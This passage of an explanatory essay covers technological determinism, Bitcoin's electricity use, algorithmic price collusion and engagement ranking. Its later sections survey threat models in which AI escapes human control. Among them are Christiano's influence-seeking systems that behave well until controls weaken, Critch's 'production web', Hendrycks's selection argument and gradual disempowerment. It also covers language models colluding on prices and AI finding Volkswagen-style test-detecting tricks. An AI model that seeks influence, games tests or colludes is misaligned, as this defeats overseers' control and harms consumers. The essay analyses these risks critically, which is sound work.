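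$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+g)^t.$$

If adopters start at 1% of the total, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters starts at 1 to 99. For adopters to reach half, the ratio has to grow 99-fold, to 1 to 1. If it grows 3% a year, this takes $\ln 99 / \ln 1.03$, or about 155 years. At 10% a year, it takes about 48 years.

| Yearly growth of the ratio | Years to reach half | Years to reach 90% |
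|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 683 |
| 3% | 155 | 230 |
| 10% | 48 | 71 |

With growth of 3%, adopters still have only about 4% of the total after 50 years and 16% after 100. A historian who studied only the first 50 years would correctly find that nearly everybody had ignored or rejected the technology, while one who studied the whole period would correctly find a steady takeover. Dafoe's mechanism therefore allows for both individual choice and a large-scale pattern. People can refuse the technology for any reason, and the result is the same as long as those who refuse lose ground to adopters.

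The spread of a technology can reinforce itself, because each adopter puts more pressure on the rest to adopt it. This can happen without the technology having goals or anyone wanting the outcome. Suppose two neighbouring countries both buy expensive missiles because each fears the other. They end up poorer and as insecure as before, but neither can safely stop first.

Dafoe regards this mechanism as a special case of a broader theory, in which people try out different technologies and their surroundings determine which ones last. The results will look deterministic when armies and markets select the technologies, but much more like what constructivists describe when the tastes of different social groups do, as with the early bicycle.

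### When competition doesn't force anything

The outcome in the model depends on $g$, which need not be large or even positive. With an advantage of 1% a year, adopters need more than four and a half centuries to make up half of the total. Few advantages stay constant for that long, and people have time to invent something else or change the rules. Where competition is weak, as it was for Japan before 1853, the mechanism may have little effect for generations.

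Competition also selects only for things that affect wealth or power. An army with steamships will usually beat one without them, but the colour of the ships makes no difference. Competition may therefore explain why every large country has an electricity grid, but not why Japan's grid runs at two frequencies.

People can also make agreements that change the sign of $g$. If adopters would gain 3% a year but treaty penalties take away 4%, their share shrinks. The restrictions on trading CFCs worked roughly this way. But the treaty must bind anyone who could gain by breaking it, and states are most tempted to cheat when the advantage is greatest. A ban may therefore succeed because people can resist a powerful technology, or only because the technology wasn't worth much.

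The theory is also circular if "competitive" technologies are simply the ones that spread. It makes a testable claim only if one can measure a technology's advantage before knowing the outcome, for example by comparing the range of two guns or the cost of two ways of making cloth.

On Dafoe's view, competition between countries also seems to be in control, rather than technology itself. The pressure on Japan came from a navy and the government that sent it. Countries have sometimes changed how they compete. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and are now allies with an open border. Their armies no longer have to match each other's weapons, even though both countries have far more advanced technology than in 1945.

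### The dispute over "The future of AI is already written"

In October 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, revived the argument about determinism in an essay on AI. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that civilisation will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water.

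Their first body of evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of extracting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on almost identical telephones.

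These cases show that individual inventors are often replaceable. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But he and Héroult had read much the same chemistry and hoped to sell to much the same manufacturers, so the fact that they found the same process is little evidence of what a society with different science or markets would have invented. The evidence is also biased, because patent fights draw attention to rival inventors, and nobody notices an invention that was never thought of. Inventing a technology also doesn't determine how people will use it. From 1893, a company in Budapest used telephone lines to read news and play concerts to subscribers, much as a radio station would.

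Societies that had no contact are better evidence, because they couldn't share knowledge. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Both had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, money, taxes and monumental buildings. The essay compares this with the similar eyes that vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately.

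Luke Drago, co-founder of another AI company, Workshop Labs, replied that the comparison leaves out the differences. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts, although the Maya built wide, paved roads. A common explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that they could have used wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry packs. He also mentions Roman concrete, which builders stopped making for many centuries.

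The wheel is a fair counterexample to any claim that isolated societies must develop the same technologies. It does little to weaken Dafoe's version, in which societies that fall behind lose out when they have to compete with a stronger rival. The Aztecs had no steel or cannon, and Cortés took their capital in 1521. Technology was only part of the cause, because he also had thousands of local allies and smallpox had killed many of the defenders.

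Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restricted some technologies, including nuclear power, but say this is easy when there are good substitutes, such as coal and gas. They think the real test is a technology that offers a large advantage and has no substitute. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to prevent it. They consider human cloning a harder case, but argue that it would take decades to give any country an advantage, so it's too early to draw conclusions.

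The essay's main example, nuclear weapons, is weaker than it sounds. Nine states have them, though in 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five might within about a decade. South Africa built several and dismantled them, and Sweden stopped its programme before building any. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s. The essay is right that nobody has managed to abolish the technology, but many countries that could have built a bomb decided not to, partly because of treaties and partly because allies promised to protect them.

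Drago's best example of steering technology is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for decades when coal was cheaper, and the subsidies helped manufacturers cut their costs. Renewables now supply about a third of the world's electricity. This counts against the claim that technologies arrive in a fixed order, but it doesn't refute the idea that they arrive eventually, because somebody might have developed cheap solar panels without the subsidies. Even so, a delay of thirty years would have put a great deal more carbon dioxide into the air. Drago also cites the space race, in which governments put people on the Moon long before any market would have paid for it.

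He also complains that the essay's claim is unfalsifiable. If a society fails to develop something, a determinist can say that it wasn't important enough, or that it will come later. That is a serious problem for the general claim, which gives no dates. The prediction about AI is more definite. Barnett and colleagues expect machines that replace workers entirely to outcompete machines that assist them. They say a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no people. This argument about cost is plausible where customers care only about a clean room, but weaker for jobs where people want a human being or the law requires one to take responsibility.

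Some critics accept much of the determinism but reject the conclusion. The essay *human agency at stake* agrees that automation is inevitable, but argues that who owns the machines and who benefits from them is not. *Water Above the Ocean* comes from a self-described believer in technological determinism who worries about AI for that reason. If governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, they may have less reason to treat them well. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, think that full automation will bring abundance and medical cures and that people should be glad of it, though even proof that it is coming wouldn't show that it is good.

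Critics can easily charge that the essay's talk of inevitability hides who decides, because the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago argues that people who really thought automation inevitable wouldn't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe answered the broader complaint that talk of inevitable AI deprives citizens of agency. He said reformers need a realistic idea of what they can change, or they will waste their efforts where the system is most resistant to change.

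People can sensibly try to hurry something they think is coming anyway, and Barnett and colleagues say this is their aim, so Drago's point about recruiting isn't quite right. But if their recruits can speed up automation, other people can presumably delay it. In the table above, cutting the adopters' advantage from 10% a year to 3% delays the halfway point by 107 years, which is more than two careers for anyone whose job depends on the timing.

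## Has software already changed markets and public life in ways its makers did not plan?

The founders of Mechanize wrote mostly about machines that will replace workers in the future, but software already makes a huge number of small decisions that nobody reviews. Unlike a car, which turns left because a driver turns the wheel, a petrol station's pricing program can detect that the station across the road has cut its price, calculate a response and change the sign while the manager is asleep. The manager installed the program to make a profit, but nobody chose the new price.

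Some software senses its surroundings, adjusts to them and acts without a person taking each step. People still set its objective, but they do so before they know what the software will do to achieve it. It can therefore produce results its makers did not plan, even when it does exactly what they asked.

### Why a higher Bitcoin price uses more electricity

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank in charge of it. Many computers keep copies of a shared record of payments, and people called miners compete to add the next batch of payments, or block. A miner's machine runs the block and a trial number through a formula that gives a random-looking result, and the block is valid only if that result begins with enough zeros. There is no shortcut, so the machine tries one number after another, using electricity each time. The first miner to succeed receives 3.125 new coins plus any fees users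 have offered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026).

The software targets one block every ten minutes, or about 144 a day. Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, it compares the actual pace with the target and makes the puzzle harder if blocks have come too quickly or easier if they have come too slowly.

If the price of bitcoin doubles, the reward for a block is worth twice as much, so miners switch on old machines and buy new ones. Blocks arrive too quickly for a while, until the puzzle gets harder and the pace returns to 144 a day. The miners then use far more electricity to produce the same number of blocks. Because the rules also limit the size of each block, the network can't process any more payments than before.

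The reward sets a rough ceiling on how much electricity miners can afford. If $P$ is the price of a coin in dollars and $c$ is the price of a kilowatt-hour, the most they can buy in a year without losing money is

$$E_{\max} = \frac{365 \times 144 \times 3.125 \times P}{c}.$$

On 5 March 2026 one bitcoin cost about $70,995. Miners were earning 450 new bitcoins a day, worth about $32 million. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* assumes that miners pay an average of $0.05 per kilowatt-hour for electricity. At that rate, the most electricity they could buy with their income from new bitcoins is about 639 million kilowatt-hours a day, or 233 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. If bitcoin's price doubled, that limit would double to about 466 TWh a year.

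The latest Cambridge estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use is about 190 TWh a year as of December 2025, up from 138 TWh in June 2024. The new figure is preliminary and comes from a talk by the Cambridge researcher Alexander Neumüller, reported in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge study* (2025) puts the earlier figure at about 0.5% of the world's electricity consumption.

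The ceiling and the estimate are for different dates, and bitcoin's price was higher for most of 2025 than in March 2026. Miners earned about $17.2 billion in 2025, according to The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025), enough to buy 344 TWh at five cents a kilowatt-hour. So they seem to have spent a little over half of their income on electricity, and the rest went to machines, buildings, staff and profit. This share depends heavily on the assumed price of electricity. At seven cents, the March ceiling would be only 167 TWh, less than Cambridge's estimate of miners' use three months earlier.

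Cambridge's own figures also differ. *Myth*, by the fund seller 21shares, cites about 151 TWh from Cambridge's daily index. The index comes from a model that assumes miners run only profitable machines, so using it to prove that electricity use follows the coin's price would be circular. The 190 TWh figure is better evidence because it is based largely on a survey of miners with a little more than half of the network's computing power.

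Events also support the link with price. As trading activity faded after 2024, fees fell from about 7% of miners' revenue to about 1%, yet electricity use rose. When the price fell from about $78,000 to $58,100 in November 2026, miners switched off older machines, and on 14 November the software made the puzzle 9.13% easier (*Bitcoin Kurs* (2026)). Some miners soon came back, and by 24 November the Turkish news report *Bitcoin ağındaki işlem gücü kritik seviyede* forecast that the puzzle would become about 9.5% harder again.

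Miners respond to AI companies' demand for electricity as well as to price. Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout* cites an estimate by the investment firm CoinShares that AI work earns about $1.5 million a year in profit per megawatt, against $0.5 million for mining. Bitcoin's computing power fell by 10% in the first half of 2026, and listed mining companies cut theirs by 15%. But according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026), much of the electricity those companies stopped using for mining went to AI. The decline in mining therefore didn't necessarily reduce electricity use.

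### Did anyone plan this?

In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, its inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, compared miners to gold miners and wrote that they would use computing time and electricity. In an email that November, Nakamoto predicted that mining would pass to specialists with farms of purpose-built machines. In January 2009, Hal Finney, who received the first Bitcoin payment, was already wondering how to reduce carbon emissions if Bitcoin became widely used. The electricity use was therefore more an accepted side effect than a surprise, although there is no sign that either of them expected it to reach the consumption of a medium-sized country.

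The currency's spread probably reinforces itself to some extent, since a coin is more useful when more people accept it, and a rising price attracts buyers who hope it will keep rising. Mining works differently, because each new machine makes the puzzle harder for everyone else and so reduces what the next miner can expect to earn. The reward also halves about every four years. After the next halving, at the March 2026 price, the ceiling on electricity use would be 117 TWh instead of 233, unless fees made up the difference.

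The cryptographer Ralph Merkle takes a much bolder view in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), calling Bitcoin "the first example of a new form of life". He writes that it lives because it can pay people to keep it alive, anyone can run a copy of its code, and the network discards corrupted copies. He thinks nobody can change or stop it. In his view, it could die only if people stopped wanting the service, because it would then have no money to pay anyone and would "starve to death".

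Unlike a car, Bitcoin pays the people who maintain it, and no manager has to approve each payment. But its rules pay everyone by the same formula and can't offer more to win back miners who leave. The software also adjusts mining difficulty automatically, but like a thermostat, it is following a fixed rule, in this case about block times, and isn't choosing a way to survive. By the tests for likeness to life applied earlier to cars, Bitcoin would do well on copying but badly on growth and self-repair without people.

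People can change Bitcoin whenever enough of them agree to run different software, and they had done so before Merkle claimed that nobody could. In August 2010, someone exploited a bug to create 184 billion coins, thousands of times the total the rules allow. Developers published a fix within hours, miners adopted it, and the false coins disappeared from the record.

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, is an even better counterexample. It also relied on mining until 15 September 2022, when its community switched to proof of stake, in which people who want to add blocks deposit coins that they can lose if they cheat. They don't have to race each other, so they have no reason to burn electricity. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026) gives a power draw of about 2.4 gigawatts before the switch, or 21 TWh a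 year. The network now uses 0.00787 TWh a year, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

Ethereum's developers had prepared for years to move the network away from mining. In 2015 they added a timer to the code, called the difficulty bomb, to make mining steadily slower and press everyone to switch. They delayed it several times because the replacement wasn't ready, but unlike the builders of American suburbs, they had arranged early on for the old system to become inconvenient.

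The Congressional Research Service notes that some miners moved their machines to other currencies. A few kept a mined version of Ethereum running. This partly supports Merkle, because nobody could force them to stop. But most users, exchanges and developers had left, and the old version soon mattered little.

Bitcoin's users could also switch to proof of stake, but they don't want to. Miners' machines would lose their value, and many owners think proof of stake gives too much power to the richest holders. Governments could also reduce mining, but it is hard for one to do so alone. When China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, many miners moved abroad and others carried on illegally. The problem resembles the one with CFCs, except that there is no treaty on mining and no group of countries that badly wants one.

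### Can pricing programs learn to collude?

Bitcoin's software follows rules that a person could work through by hand. Some pricing programs instead learn from experience, so even their makers may not know in advance what the programs will do.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested such programs in "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion". They simulated a market with two firms selling similar products. In each round, each firm's program saw the last pair of prices and picked a new price from a list of 15. It kept a table, $Q$, with a score for every price in every situation, and after each round it updated one score:

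$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

Here $s$ is the last pair of prices, $p$ is the price the program has just tried, $\pi$ is the profit it made, and $s'$ is the new pair of prices. The last term is the best score available in the new situation, so a price scores higher if it leads to good future rounds. The economists set $\delta$ to 0.95, which gives future profits a lot of weight. $\alpha$ controls how fast new experience replaces old. The programs began by trying prices mostly at random and gradually chose the highest-scoring ones more often.

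Each product cost 1 to make. If both firms had looked only at the current round, competition would have driven the price to about 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92. The programs usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. They captured about 70 to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made over competition, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

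High prices don't prove collusion, because badly designed programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. So the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response. Prices then rose back over several rounds, and by that time the program that had cut first had usually lost more than it gained. Cartels punish members that cut prices in the same way, and the programs had learned to do this by trial and error.

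However, the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their behavior stabilized. If a shop changed its prices daily, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, so firms would have to train the programs in a simulation first, and it isn't clear that what they learned would work against real rivals. Collusion was also harder with more competitors, and the programs' share of the extra monopoly profit fell to about 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that some apparently collusive results come from programs that explored too little, in which case better programs might compete harder.

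### Evidence from German petrol stations

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for the same effect in a real market. German petrol stations have to report every price change to the authorities, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. The economists didn't know which stations had bought it, so they counted a station as an adopter if it suddenly began to change its prices more often and by smaller amounts, and to respond faster to rivals.

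Stations with no competitor nearby earned no more after adopting the software, although they should have if it had simply been better at estimating demand. Where two stations competed, profit margins didn't change when only one of them adopted it. When both did, margins rose by about 28%, according to the first version of the study in 2020. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted it, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn not to undercut each other.

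Stations might also have adopted the software when they expected higher margins anyway. To reduce this problem, the economists used decisions by each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on local conditions. They still had to infer who was using the software, and they couldn't control one program and watch its rival respond, as Calvano could. The study is good evidence that the software raised prices, but only indirect evidence that the programs were punishing each other.

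Prices can also rise without sellers punishing rivals for price cuts. The economists Alexander MacKay and Zach Brown showed in 2023 that if one shop's software always matches a rival's price within minutes, the rival has little reason to lower its price. Customers may pay more even though both programs follow simple rules and neither has learned anything.

For an economist, the best evidence of collusion is a pattern of reward and punishment that keeps prices high, but American courts look for an agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, an online poster seller, agreed to plead guilty to fixing prices with rivals on Amazon, using software to carry out the deal. The case was easy to classify because people had made the agreement. When two programs learn on their own to keep prices high, neither the programs nor their owners have made an agreement in the usual legal sense.

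RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is an intermediate case. The US Justice Department sued in 2024, alleging that landlords weakened competition by sharing private data with competitors through the software. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to limits on its use of recent private data but admitted no wrongdoing. Because the possible agreement was between the landlords and a common supplier, regulators could question people and examine contracts.

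### What language models add

Language models make the problem more of a practical concern because they don't need a million rounds of training on a particular market. In "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models such as GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. Within 300 rounds, pairs of models settled on prices well above the competitive level.

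The researchers instructed each model to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without realising that the wording mattered. The researchers also found concerns about starting a price war in the plans that the models wrote for themselves between rounds. When they changed the text of those plans, the prices changed too, which makes it more likely that these concerns were affecting the prices.

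These results come from laboratory experiments with models that are now old, and most of the markets had only two sellers. But they show that an owner can ask a model to pursue profit, which is legal, and get behaviour that would be illegal if two managers agreed on it.

High prices are an unintended effect only if the owners didn't want them. Owners want higher margins, and one who suspects that the software is keeping prices up and leaves it running has accepted the result. The programs pursue a goal in the narrow sense that a chess program does, since they choose prices for profit and adjust them when a rival changes its own. There is less evidence that their spread reinforces itself. The German figures suggest that a station gains more from adopting the software when its neighbour already has, but the study didn't show that stations adopted it for that reason.

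The owners could stop it by limiting what the software may do. Regulators could also test a program before firms use it, as Calvano tested his. They could make a copy of the program cut its price and watch another respond, which would be much harder to do with two suspicious managers.

### How ranking by engagement works

Social media companies have to decide which posts to show first, since most users could never read everything. Many rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, such as by liking, sharing or replying. Companies can measure engagement immediately, but it's hard to measure whether someone was glad to have read a post.

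Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code in 2023. For each post, the system estimated the chance of several reactions and multiplied each chance by a weight. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of getting a like from you and a 1% chance of getting a reply. Its score is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 13.5 \times 0.01 = 0.235$. If a political insult has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of an angry reply, it scores $0.025 + 0.54 = 0.565$ and ranks above the photo.

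Twitter's engineers had anticipated part of this problem. They multiplied the chance that a user would mute the author or ask to see less of such posts by −74. A 0.3% chance would take 0.222 off the insult's score, leaving 0.343. The insult would still rank above the photo, because many people reply to posts that annoy them without telling the company they want to see fewer.

In "Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media" (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter users wanted the posts its ranking algorithm chose for them. In early 2023 they collected these posts for about 800 people, along with the newest posts from the accounts those people followed, and asked them about both. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. The political posts it chose were also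 more hostile to the other side, and users didn't prefer them to the newest ones.

Users slightly preferred the system's ranked posts overall, so it wasn't simply failing. When the researchers instead ranked posts by what people said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but people saw fewer posts from the other political side. People's answers aren't a perfect guide either, since someone may enjoy a quarrel and be embarrassed to admit it.

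### Does it change people's politics?

The largest experiments ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, with first results published in 2023. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for about three months. The study included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom kept the usual feed for comparison. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content, but more political content and about two-thirds more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and knowledge didn't change measurably. In another experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut how much people saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and this had no measurable effect on their attitudes either.

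These results are strong evidence against the idea that ranking quickly turns moderate people into extremists. But Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation, so its usual ranking may have been worse than the one in the experiment.

Later experiments on X did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Some saw more posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and some saw fewer. Seeing fewer made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them cooler by a similar amount. These effects were small, but the experiment was short. It shows that hostile posts affect people's feelings,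 but it did not measure how much of that hostility X's ranking adds in normal use.

In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested the effect of X's feed ranking on about 5,000 American users, and they published the results in *Nature* in 2026. Over seven weeks, people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on several issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but did not become more hostile to the other party. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw in the chronological feed.

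X in 2023 and Facebook in 2020 had different owners, users and ranking systems, so the results can all be correct. The effect of ranking on political attitudes seems to depend on what the ranking promotes, and the average effect over a few weeks is usually small or undetectable.

These experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so they could not measure how politicians and newspapers adapt to the ranking. In 2018 Facebook gave more weight to comments and shares, saying that it wanted more meaningful contact between friends. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, a Polish party's social media team told the company that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from about half to 80%. If many parties did this, even people who never open Facebook would hear angrier politics. The Polish party's shift is also an example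 of what Winner called reverse adaptation, because the party changed its message to suit the means of sending it.

The party's account is the best evidence here of self-reinforcing spread, though of a style of post rather than of the ranking software. Angry posts get replies, the ranking shows them to more people, and other writers copy the style. Ranking systems also pursue a goal in the same narrow sense as pricing programs. They select posts for the reactions they are predicted to get and change the selection when a user stops reacting, but they don't decide that engagement is worth having or plan to protect it. Some newer systems might be able to do that.

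Facebook probably didn't intend to make politics angrier in 2018, but its own researchers soon warned that this was happening, and the company was slow to act on some of their proposals. In 2017 it had counted an angry-face reaction as worth five likes. After it cut the weight to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and violent content and used Facebook as much as before, according to internal data reported by the Washington Post. At least in this case, the company could have made the change three years earlier with almost no drop in use.

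The drop in time spent on the chronological feed suggests that bigger changes would reduce people's use of a platform more, and a company that makes them alone may lose users to a rival. Governments can require all the companies to change at once. Since 2023 the European Union has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, but the companies can still make the ranked feed the default.

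## What changes when a technology can pursue goals?

A ranking system can choose which post you see next, but it can't rent a server, email a journalist or hire somebody to do a job. An AI agent with the right tools can do all three. Cars remade cities, forests and salmon streams without having goals, so one might argue that AI systems with goals could remake much more.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because having goals doesn't make something spread. People wiped out wolves, which pursue goals, across most of western Europe, while farmers grow wheat, which has none, on more than 200 million hectares. Cars spread more like wheat, because people wanted them, built them and paved roads for them. Their history shows how much a technology can change the world when people want it, but it gives no reason to think that people would want a machine with goals of its own.

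### What agents add

Agents differ from cars in ways that could matter. They can plan, so someone who asks an agent to organise a conference doesn't have to list the steps and may never learn what they were. They can also adapt to resistance. When pedestrians ignored the painted crossings of the 1920s, the motor clubs came up with another approach, whereas a lobbyist's agent could come up with one itself.

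Agents are also easy to copy. A company can run as many copies of an agent as it can afford chips and electricity for, and every copy starts with the same skills. By contrast, making another car takes a factory, and a new driver needs weeks or months of practice.

The most important difference is probably that agents can take over tasks people used to do. The spread of the car depended on grocers, surveyors, councillors and jurors. Most of them went along with it, but they could have refused, and in the Netherlands enough people eventually did. If software picks the site for a shop, drafts the zoning rule and manages the building work, fewer people can refuse, or even notice.

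An agent that works against its owner is still a bad product, and the owner will normally replace it. Anyone who expects agents to escape human control therefore has to explain why this check would fail. One explanation is that an agent might pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, and people might not be able to correct it in time. Another is that people could lose control even if every agent did what its owner asked, because competition would keep pushing people to hand over more decisions to agents.

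### An agent with the wrong goal

In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue a purpose its users did not really want. He described a draughts program, written by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, that learned from its games and could beat Samuel after ten or twenty hours. Wiener worried about machines that act too fast for anyone to interrupt them. Before starting one, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He compared the danger to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

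Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. He was right about his own program, whose only goal was to win at draughts. But a programmer can set a goal without specifying the method. The pricing programs, for example, learned to punish price cuts. That is enough for Wiener's warning to apply, since the couple in the story got exactly the money they asked for, by a means they hadn't chosen.

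Modern AI raises a further problem, because developers don't write the goal into the system but train it, repeatedly adjusting it to improve its score. The second part of AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" describes how this could go wrong. Suppose a company trains an agent to handle complaints and scores it by how satisfied the customers are. The agent might try to help customers, or it might seek influence and satisfy them so that the company will give it more responsibility. Both kinds of agent get high scores, so training may produce either.

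Christiano thought an influence-seeking system would behave well for as long as doing so helped it gain influence. By the time it no longer did, companies, governments and armies might rely on many such systems. If a war, cyberattack or natural disaster weakened the usual controls, some systems would start to act in their own interests. Others might then find that cooperating with people no longer benefited them either. People could face a chain of failures in systems they depended on to run the world.

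The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that training will often produce systems that seek influence. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often this would happen. The answer has to come from experiments, and researchers have since observed some AI models behaving deceptively in tests.

### Losing control without a rogue agent

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch sets out the other explanation. He starts with a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It doesn't much matter who walks in front. Critch calls this kind of process "robust" because it survives interference with any one member, and "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't depend on who does what. If you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier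 to change the whole group's mind than that person's alone.

His main example is an imaginary "production web", which develops roughly like this:

1. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that recommends profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so the rest adopt it. Some replace even their chief executives.
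3. The most automated companies make deals faster than the others and increasingly trade among themselves. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, and in time they need nothing from companies outside the web.
4. One company builds a version that can improve the software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who get generous retirement packages.
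5. The companies sell people huge quantities of cheap goods. They stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose track of them. It is hard to bring a legal case against them, because antitrust law asks mainly whether consumers are worse off.
6. People eventually agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives, but they now depend on the companies and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run short.

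In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third, the banks automate themselves to keep up. All the versions end the same way because competition replaces slower ways of producing things with faster ones, no matter who automates first. Dafoe similarly describes how competition forces people to adopt technologies. Critch advises against treating the process as an agent. It is better described as self-reinforcing spread.

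Adding a person to the process doesn't necessarily help. Critch also imagines two countries that each threaten to destroy the other if their sensors detect an attack. In one version, computers retaliate automatically, and in the other, officials have orders to retaliate when the computers signal them to. A false alarm starts the same war in both versions.

One reader objected in a comment that Critch assumes companies always make the most efficient change, when big firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may rebel. Another thought the story was a distraction because the biggest problems do concern the goals of AI systems, and added that Christiano had made a similar comment. The story does seem to rely on misaligned software. Critch says the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, and a company that really served its shareholders wouldn't let them suffocate.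 He could fairly answer that no shareholder wants polluted air today either, but none gains much by cleaning up one company alone. Still, courts can stop a factory from poisoning a river however cheap its products are, so the story ends as it does only if environmental law fails as well as antitrust law.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition would produce misaligned AI by favouring systems that deceive people, gain power and make human workers unnecessary. He reasoned that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, as car designs roughly do. The systems vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and people copy some more than others. Hendrycks called the favoured behaviour "selfish", meaning that it helps a system spread at others' expense,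 whether or not the system is conscious. Evolution also produces cooperation, but mostly between relatives or partners who can return a favour, and people might have little to offer an advanced AI.

AI systems probably meet Lewontin's conditions about as well as cars do, although there are few separate lines to select from because only a few companies train the largest models. It is more doubtful that selection would make AI systems selfish. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in "The Selfish Machine?" that AI development looks more like domestication, in which breeders can select for obedience, as they have with dogs. They agreed with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without supervision.

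However, selection by people protects them only from faults they can detect. A dog breeder can see whether a puppy bites, but the buyer of an AI system may see only its results. Regulators judged diesel cars by a laboratory test, for example, and about 11 million Volkswagens had software that fully controlled emissions only when it detected the test. Regulators approved these cars, and people bought them, without knowing why they did so well. Volkswagen's engineers added the software on purpose, but an AI system could find a similar trick during training.

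### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if AI never becomes selfish. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but more because these systems depend on people and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

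For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI could do almost every job better and more cheaply, employers would have little reason to pay people, and firms would have less reason to sell to them.

People might still get richer for a while. If the economy grew to twenty times its size while wages fell from 60% of income to 6%, workers as a group would earn twice as much as before despite their smaller share. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative" disempowerment. In the "absolute" version, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and food becomes unaffordable even though entertainment costs almost nothing.

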